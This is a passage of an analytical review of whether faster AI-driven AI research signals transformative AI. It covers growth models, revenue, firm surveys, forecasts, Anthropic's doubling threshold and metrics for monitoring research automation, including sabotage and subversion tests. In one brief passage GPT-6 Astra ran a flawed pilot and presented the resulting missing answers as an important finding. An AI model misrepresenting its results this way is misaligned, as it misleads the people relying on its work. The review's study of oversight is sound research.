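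Given what has happened since, the critics' best reply is that Erdil and Barnett compare ordinary jobs with the full automation of research, but research speeds up long before it is fully automated. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not been exposed to. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments, and their best result achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gains. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view that doing a whole research project takes abilities that current AI lacks. Yet METR concluded in the same autumn that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

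Both sides could therefore be partly right. AI could speed up research considerably while people still do the hardest parts, then spread through the wider economy, and only later automate research fully. In that case the speedup would come before transformative AI, but full automation of research would come too late to be a warning.

### Faster research without a changed economy

Both sides have so far assumed that AI good enough to speed up research will eventually do other work too. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption in their model of narrow and broad capabilities. In the model, only narrow capabilities help to find better algorithms, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency does not depend on broad ones. It can be met even if economic output barely changes.

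For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the condition needs a third term:

direct effect + effect through narrow capabilities + superelasticity > 1

The superelasticity measures how the benefit of efficiency to broad capabilities changes as efficiency rises. It is negative if each further 1% gain in efficiency improves ordinary work less than the one before.

AI research can speed up while progress in broad capabilities slows down. In the earlier worked example, the first two terms added up to 1.1, so efficiency accelerated. Suppose that every one per cent gain in efficiency also reduces the benefit for broad capabilities by 0.2 per cent, which brings the total for broad capabilities to 0.9. By the time efficiency has risen 32-fold, it is growing 1.4 times as fast as at the start. But the benefit for broad capabilities has halved, so they are growing only 0.7 times as fast.

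Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if larger training runs were enough to make AI better than people at improving algorithms, but a shortage of data held back its other practical skills. They find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

Faster AI research would then come before transformative AI but predict it poorly, because it would also happen in many futures where the economy hardly changes.

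The two kinds of capability overlap. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to cover many tasks that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, which also have economic value. They imagine breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while progress in messier fields is slow.

### When revenue comes first

Economic effects could also come before faster research and help cause it, because revenue from AI pays for the chips that make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can happen within a single company, long before AI visibly affects national output. They consider it obvious that this is already happening.

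This loop can sustain an acceleration without automated research if the effect of capabilities on a company's budget, multiplied by the combined effect of compute and data on capabilities, exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues leave measuring this to future work, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of the threshold. They put the effect of compute on capabilities at 6.5. If data is left out, each additional ECI point would then have to raise the chip budget by more than about 15 per cent, the same threshold as for research effort.

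Revenue growth has come fairly close to this threshold. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The best ECI score rises by about 14 points a year, so revenue grew by about 12 per cent per point in 2025 (4.7^(1/14) ≈ 1.12). That gives the revenue loop a strength of about 0.7, and the early 2026 rate would bring it to almost 1. If each ECI point adds 5 per cent to research effort, the research loop has a strength of only about 0.3.

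This calculation treats all of the growth in revenue as the result of better models, although some customers would have bought the old models once they had heard of them. If better models caused half of the growth in 2025, the revenue loop's strength falls to just under 0.4. Revenue would still speed up progress slightly more than automated research does.

Early 2026 may also have been unusual. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the first quarter at a rate that would multiply it 81-fold in a year. He thinks this could not last, because there were too few chips to serve that many customers. OpenAI's growth has since slowed. Fortune reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, 2026).

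A developer's budget can also grow faster than its revenue. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors fund most of developers' spending, based on their expectations. Investors can pay for chips years before customers would have, so AI progress can accelerate before automated research or economic effects become substantial. It can slow again if investors lose confidence.

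More money doesn't always buy more chips. The price of compute used to fall by about 30 per cent a year, but Todd says it rose by 30 per cent over four months in early 2026. A company whose revenue grew by 30 per cent over the same months could rent no more chips than before. A shortage also forces developers to choose between running AI for customers and for their own researchers. The more useful AI becomes for research, the more chips they may want to keep for themselves, which would delay AI's effects on everyone else.

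Local opposition makes the shortage worse. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. If Erdil and Barnett are right that people will notice AI taking jobs, opposition is likely to grow just as developers need more data centres.

Revenue growth of this kind is still far from transformative AI. OpenAI's $50 billion a year is about 1 per cent of the $5 trillion the US spends on capital investment, by Erdil and Barnett's figures. But revenue has an advantage over most benchmarks for forecasters. Todd calls it the hardest measure to game, because customers rarely keep paying for something that doesn't help them.

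### What firms report

The data on ordinary firms look very different from the records of AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Firm Data on AI* (2026), in which Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If productivity means output per worker, these forecasts imply a slight fall in employment.

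A gain of 1.4 per cent over three years is less than half a percentage point a year. Adding that to the typical US labour productivity growth of 1.9 per cent a year would be a welcome improvement, but far short of an industrial revolution.

Executives may overlook some of the effects, because many benefits go to people who use AI for free or for much less than it is worth to them. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would want in return for giving up chatbots. The answers imply that users gain substantially more than AI companies receive in revenue.

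But the survey mostly covers a period when AI could complete very few paid projects from start to finish. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Nearly half of the failures were below a professional standard, and more than a third were incomplete or malformed.

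Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This is good evidence against a purely narrow acceleration, because clients pay for these projects and a computer can't easily score most of them. But the projects are easier to hand over than most jobs, because they come with a written brief and a freelancer can do them without knowing much about the client's business.

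A rise of this size could matter much more to firms than the earlier improvements did. Suppose a project takes a professional ten hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes two. If the attempt isn't good enough, the professional has to do the project from scratch.

| Share of AI attempts that are good enough | Average hours per project when AI tries first |
|---|---|
| 2.5 per cent | 11.8 |
| 21 per cent | 9.9 |
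| 41 per cent | 7.9 |
| 90 per cent | 3.0 |

In this example, AI saves no time until it succeeds at 20 per cent of projects. A firm that tried the best agent of October 2025 would have wasted nearly two hours on every project, so its executives would have been right to report no benefit. With a success rate of 41 per cent, the firm would save about a fifth of its project time. The lack of an effect up to early 2026 is therefore weak evidence about later years. Economic effects could stay close to zero through years of rapid progress and then appear quite suddenly.

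### A test on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff's work shows how the same threshold applies in one organisation. Its researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees.

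Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had handed it in. The remaining third may also be the harder part. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment with an answer-length limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models being tested. Astra and the other models doing Epoch AI's work did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

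When AI reaches the standard, work can change quickly. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it in its daily work.

In November, Hong tested newer models and found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The two score about the same on the ECI, so their 17-point gap on real work is a reason not to use the index to predict economic effects. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

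These weaknesses would limit the models in AI research as well as elsewhere. The models are therefore less likely to gain narrow research capabilities without broader ones, because whatever improves their judgement in research might also help them with an employer's other work.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Even AI that did most work well might change the economy slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a long series of tasks that complement each other, so the slowest tasks, which they call weak links, limit total output. At an elasticity of 0.5, as with labour and compute, making half of the tasks a thousand times as productive might only double output.

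Jones and Tonetti apply this to American history and find that the productivity of machines has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than that of people. But the economy benefited mainly because machines kept taking over new tasks. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the US would have had essentially no growth in total factor productivity from then to 2023, even if machines had improved just as much. Rapid progress in the things AI already does well may therefore add little to output until AI can do more of the remaining tasks.

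They also simulate a future in which automation gradually takes over both production and research. Growth speeds up for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5 per cent a year or more, but the early gains are small. Output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. That is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year up to 2040 and 0.7 points a year over the next two decades.

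Jones and Tonetti modeled three long-run scenarios. In one, machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite. In another, a few tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. The third lies in between. For the first 75 years, output per person is very similar in all three. If Jones and Tonetti are right, economic data would be no better than research speed as an early sign of which path the world is on.

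The simulation is a weak guide to dates. Jones and Tonetti base it on how quickly earlier machines took over tasks, and AI could be much faster. They also estimated the share of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, and they warn that their numbers are likely to change. Other economists disagree widely even about the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate, in a reply, of 0.7 points. The general point about weak links doesn't depend on any of these figures.

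### Institutions

Some weak links are institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which likens AI to electricity and the internet.

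Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Erdil and Barnett about what causes the delay. Erdil and Barnett think AI will change the economy as soon as it can do enough kinds of work, which they expect to happen before it can do all of a researcher's job. Kapoor and colleagues expect a long wait even after AI can do the work. Their view makes it more likely that research uplift comes first, since AI developers have fewer rules and old habits to overcome, but it also makes uplift less useful for predicting when the economy will change.

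Kapoor and colleagues still take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to look for early signs of it. They argue that most existing tests cover tasks whose results are easy to verify, and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

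Kapoor and colleagues' main example of a slow institution is the clinical trial. Suppose it takes four years to discover a drug and eight years to test it. If AI cuts discovery to one year, patients get the drug after nine years instead of twelve. Making discovery instantaneous would save only one more year, while halving the trials would save four. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how to make trials faster, for example by doing some testing in computer simulations. How soon patients benefit would then depend largely on regulators' decisions, which we can't predict from measurements of research speed inside an AI company.

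## Forecasts and warning thresholds based on research speed

A leading indicator is something that changes before the event people want to predict. For example, economists watch building permits because builders apply for them months before construction starts. Research speed could be a leading indicator of transformative AI if it rises early enough to leave time for a response and people can measure the increase as it happens.

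A warning threshold also has to be right most of the time. It gives a false alarm if research speeds up but transformative AI doesn't follow, and it misses if transformative AI arrives without anyone having seen research speed up.

A lower threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms. A threshold based only on the pace of progress would already have misled people. Progress on the ECI became more than twice as fast with the first reasoning models, and anyone who took that as proof that AI was automating research would have raised the alarm in 2025, the year METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

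Measurements can also come late. Progress at Anthropic sped up around October 2025, but METR did not publish its estimate until November 2026. That is a long delay for a warning that some forecasters think gives only about a year's notice.

### Forecasts that rest on research speed

For its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of a 60 per cent chance of three years of progress happening in one assumes that AI has already taken over the research, so it is not comparable.

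It is too early to score the pilot's forecasts, which have about two years left to run. A doubled pace at Anthropic is halfway from the old pace to a tripled one, but METR's estimate for all developers together is only 1.4 times the old pace. The superforecasters' probability of 8 per cent now looks low.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, relies on research speed much more directly. For the takeoff forecast, they estimated how long each step towards superintelligence would take if people did the research, then divided by a multiplier for AI's help. The multiplier was 5 when AI could code better than anyone and 25 when it could do all of the research. At an average multiplier of 10, for example, a step that would take people four years takes just under five months. The forecast starts from superhuman coding in March 2027 and puts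 superintelligence within roughly a year of that. This result depends heavily on the multipliers, and nobody had data on multipliers that large.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Either his forecast or the pilot's could come true without the other, because his is about who does the research and the pilot's is about how fast AI improves.

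### What forecasters expected of 2026

An earlier forecast overestimated how fast AI would progress. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reviews arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress, perhaps including an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024, so progress had sped up, but without the expected jump.

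For 2026, most errors seem to have gone the other way. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. In August, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, judged that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in its scenario (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

Three months later, the group concluded that AI's effect on the pace of progress was about five months ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate that the pace had doubled, removed the part not due to AI, and estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a factor that high by November.

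Whether the earlier forecasts were really too low depends on whether METR is right about the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that AI could have caused most of the acceleration only if it had made researchers implausibly fast. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models.

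OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or staff they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30 per cent of the compute or 40 per cent of the staff. Tadepalli converts these answers into a speed-up factor of about 1.3, enough to raise the overall pace of progress by only 10 to 12 per cent.

That is probably too low, as Tadepalli accepts. The question also excludes any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself. If GPT-5.2 had made people 1.3 times as fast as without AI, the total speed-up would be about 1.7. The answers come from OpenAI, while METR studied Anthropic.

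| Estimate | AI's effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Lifland and colleagues' reading of METR, November 2026 | 1.7 times |
| Tadepalli's calculation from OpenAI's survey, November 2026 | 1.10 to 1.12 times |

Greenblatt's forecast was about right or slightly high if the true figure is near the bottom of this table, but much too low if METR is right. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasoning.

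Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose latest Gemini models have caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks. Catching up should have been difficult if better internal models gave OpenAI and Anthropic a decisive advantage in research. But a company can catch up for many reasons, and DeepMind may have had stronger internal models than outsiders knew.

### From research speed to a date

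To predict a date from research speed, forecasters have to assume how that speed will change. In August, Lifland and colleagues used a simple model with three inputs: how much AI speeds up coding now, how quickly that speedup is growing, and how large it must be before coding is fully automated. They defined full automation as the point when the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding.

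Kokotajlo's median estimates were a twofold speed-up now and a twentyfold speed-up when coding is fully automated. The model subtracts 1 from each, because a speed-up of 1 means no gain. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that is 21 months, so coding would be fully automated in May 2028.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumed current speed-up. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the lower result from METR's second trial, as roughly the lowest plausible value. From there, the gain would need to double almost nine times, delaying full automation until spring 2030. If the speed-up were 2 but the gain doubled every 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027.

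After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. They count it as having arrived roughly when a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
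| Continue the trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs where AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration, so the case for automated research in 2027 requires only that the recent pace continues and that research judgement keeps improving with it.

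The full model gives an earlier date because it includes the effect of further automation. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up in May to be just 1.2, the date moved later.

Several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, which makes their agreement less reassuring. In August, Lifland and colleagues also found that three methods, based on time horizons, coding speed and revenue, gave similar dates for automated coding, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign. But all three methods could be wrong in the same direction, and the group moved its forecasts for automated research much earlier within three months.

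Kokotajlo's forecasts had already moved in that direction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the spring. In August, he moved it to November 2027. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that a forecaster has been reacting too slowly, though three forecasts are too few to show a pattern.

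### Cotra's naive extrapolation

Cotra made the most dramatic forecast the day after METR's report. Cotra inferred that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, and argued that better models should speed them up even more, so that each improvement arrives sooner than the last. If the acceleration compounds this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

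The table shows how much depends on that "if". Every row starts with a pace twice the old one.

| What happens to the pace | Pace after 12 months, compared with the old pace | Progress over those 12 months, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2 times | 2.0 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 4 times | 2.9 |
| Doubles every 6 months | 8 times | 4.3 |
| Doubles every 3 months | 32 times | 10.8 |

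METR measured the pace, which starts out the same in every row. A forecaster also needs to know how quickly the pace is rising, and there is very little public evidence on that.

Several assumptions make the extrapolation naive:

- The pace at Anthropic really has doubled, and AI is the main cause.
- Labour and experimental compute count about equally, and the compute has grown at its usual rate.
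- Each new model keeps adding to research speed faster than discoveries get harder, with no new bottleneck.
- Gains on well-specified tasks carry over to the abilities that superintelligence would need.
- Nobody deliberately slows down.

Tadepalli disputes the first two, and the experiments and growth models give reasons to doubt the third. Cotra acknowledges great uncertainty about the tenfold figure. The extrapolation is useful for showing how little time there could be if all these assumptions hold, but too many of them have to be right at once for it to serve as a central forecast.

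In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same evidence more cautiously. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and notes that small differences in acceleration can move the date a lot.

### A test of uplift, not of transformative AI

These comparisons test only forecasts of research uplift. Transformative AI hasn't happened yet, so there is no past case in which to check whether faster research came first. If research uplift arrived sooner than expected in 2026, that supports the early part of the argument but doesn't settle whether economic transformation will follow.

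Lifland and colleagues connect faster AI research to transformative AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect transformative AI to take much longer usually think the hard step is going from automated AI research to transformative AI, because AI would need data from other fields. Faster progress at Anthropic gives them little reason to change their minds. Cunningham and colleagues' model also allows narrow capabilities to accelerate without broad ones.

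Davidson also separates the questions. He came to think that full automation of AI research soon was much more likely, but that an intelligence explosion afterwards was only moderately more likely.

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil still disagreed when they discussed the evidence in late November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even a 20 per cent chance is high for such a large change, but the wide gap between their estimates suggests that research speed alone won't settle the disagreement.

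A proper test would need a measure of change outside AI companies. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring how many years of progress at the old rate fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. If AI research were ten times as fast but battery research only 1.2 times as fast, the speed of AI research would be a poor guide to transformation. Cotra suspects that many people who expect very capable AI soon also expect it to change the physical world slowly.

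### Anthropic's factor of two

The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

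The second condition guards against the kind of false alarm that reasoning models could have caused. It also makes the threshold harder to apply, because someone has to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. If the pace has doubled but AI accounts for a factor of only 1.7, it is unclear whether the threshold has been crossed, because the word "plausibly" allows either answer.

The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its average over an earlier, relatively slow period, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. If the average was 15 index points a year but the fastest sustained rate was 18, a recent pace of 29 would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the policy's baseline. Anthropic would need 36 points a year to double the policy's baseline.

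Because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic can declare it met before the acceleration has fully happened. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what happened next. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

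As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. A threshold based on expectations gives earlier warning, as a leading indicator should. But outsiders can't check whether it has been met without Anthropic's internal forecasts, which the company keeps private.

### How the warning reached the public

Months earlier, in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. It recommended larger and more detailed staff surveys, along with other evidence that would show earlier where AI progress was heading.

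The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests, one of the usual indicators, had saturated by the August report and no longer distinguished much between strong models. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI had not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. The press had only the public version of the company's estimate, and the private version allowed for a speedup of more than two times.

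METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, even if those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. But METR found that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Any sharp threshold on a quantity that nobody can measure precisely has this weakness. With errors as large as METR allows for, the 1.97 it calculated is practically the same as 2.03, yet a company can truthfully report that 1.97 is below the threshold. Anthropic could avoid the problem by publishing a range, or its estimate of the probability that the true factor exceeds two.

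If the July models had crossed the threshold, almost four months passed before Anthropic announced it. At twice the earlier pace, that is equivalent to nearly eight months of progress at the earlier pace. On Cotra's extrapolation, the delay would be a large part of the time left to respond.

### Which measurements would catch an error

Chan, Padarath and colleagues had already proposed 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) to track the extent of research automation, the pace of progress and people's ability to oversee the research. The table sorts them by how they could help someone who uses research speed as a warning.

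| Metric | Main use as a check on the warning |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI research tasks | Early sign of ability, but prone to false alarms |
| Performance of AI alone, people alone and people with AI | False alarms |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | False alarms |
| Staff reports of AI use and productivity | Early sign of uplift, but prone to false alarms |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Misses |
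| How researchers divide their time | False alarms and misses |
| Defects in AI-generated work, with and without human review | False alarms |
| Number of researchers and differences in their performance | Misses |
| How a company divides its compute | Misses |
| Compute's share of research spending | Misses |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | Misses |
| Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage | Oversight only |
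| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Oversight only |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Oversight only |

The most important false alarm would occur if a company wrote far more code but didn't produce better models any sooner. Measuring compute efficiency could reveal this. If code per person rises eightfold while the compute needed to reach a fixed score keeps falling at the same rate as before, the extra code has not sped up progress in algorithms. A high defect rate could be one reason.

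Compute efficiency is an imperfect measure, though. A company could greatly reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance without raising the best performance it can achieve. Efficiency can also improve because training runs got bigger, as with the algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues studied. A sudden rise in efficiency would not show that AI caused it, so a company would need to compare the rise with changes in experimental compute and in how researchers spend their time.

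A miss is harder to catch because the company has to reveal something it would rather keep private. As AI takes over research, a company will probably use more of its compute to run its own models and spend a larger share of its research budget on compute. Its researchers will probably spend less time writing code and more time directing agents and reviewing their work. Any of these changes could reveal an acceleration that public models don't yet show.

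Staff numbers are a less reliable sign. Outsiders can estimate them from public sources such as LinkedIn, and a fall could mean that AI had replaced researchers. But Chan and colleagues warn that human labour may become more valuable shortly before full automation, because a few remaining tasks still need people. A company could therefore keep hiring until almost that point, in which case a fall in staff numbers would give almost no warning.

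Companies are most willing to publish benchmark scores and staff surveys, which are the measures most likely to cause false alarms. Good results help with marketing and recruitment, and Chan and colleagues rate both measures as not very sensitive to disclose. They rate AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive, and suggest that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry.

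Industry-wide figures would protect trade secrets but could hide a speed-up at the company that matters most. If four companies of equal size are improving at the same pace and one doubles its pace, the average rises by only 25 per cent. Governments would need to see each company's figures, even if they published only the average.

They would also need to know when a company's staff first get access to each new model. Brinsa considers these dates among the most useful information in METR's assessment, since a model may help build its successor long before the public hears of it. With only release dates, outsiders would always see an earlier stage of the feedback loop than the company had reached.

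Someone must decide in advance what even complete figures would mean. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has published measures of productivity and of AI's role in development but has not proposed values at which they would trigger limits. It also notes that some of the metrics, such as reviews of past defects, are lagging indicators. By the time engineers trace a fault to code that nobody checked properly, the company may already have used that code to train its next model.
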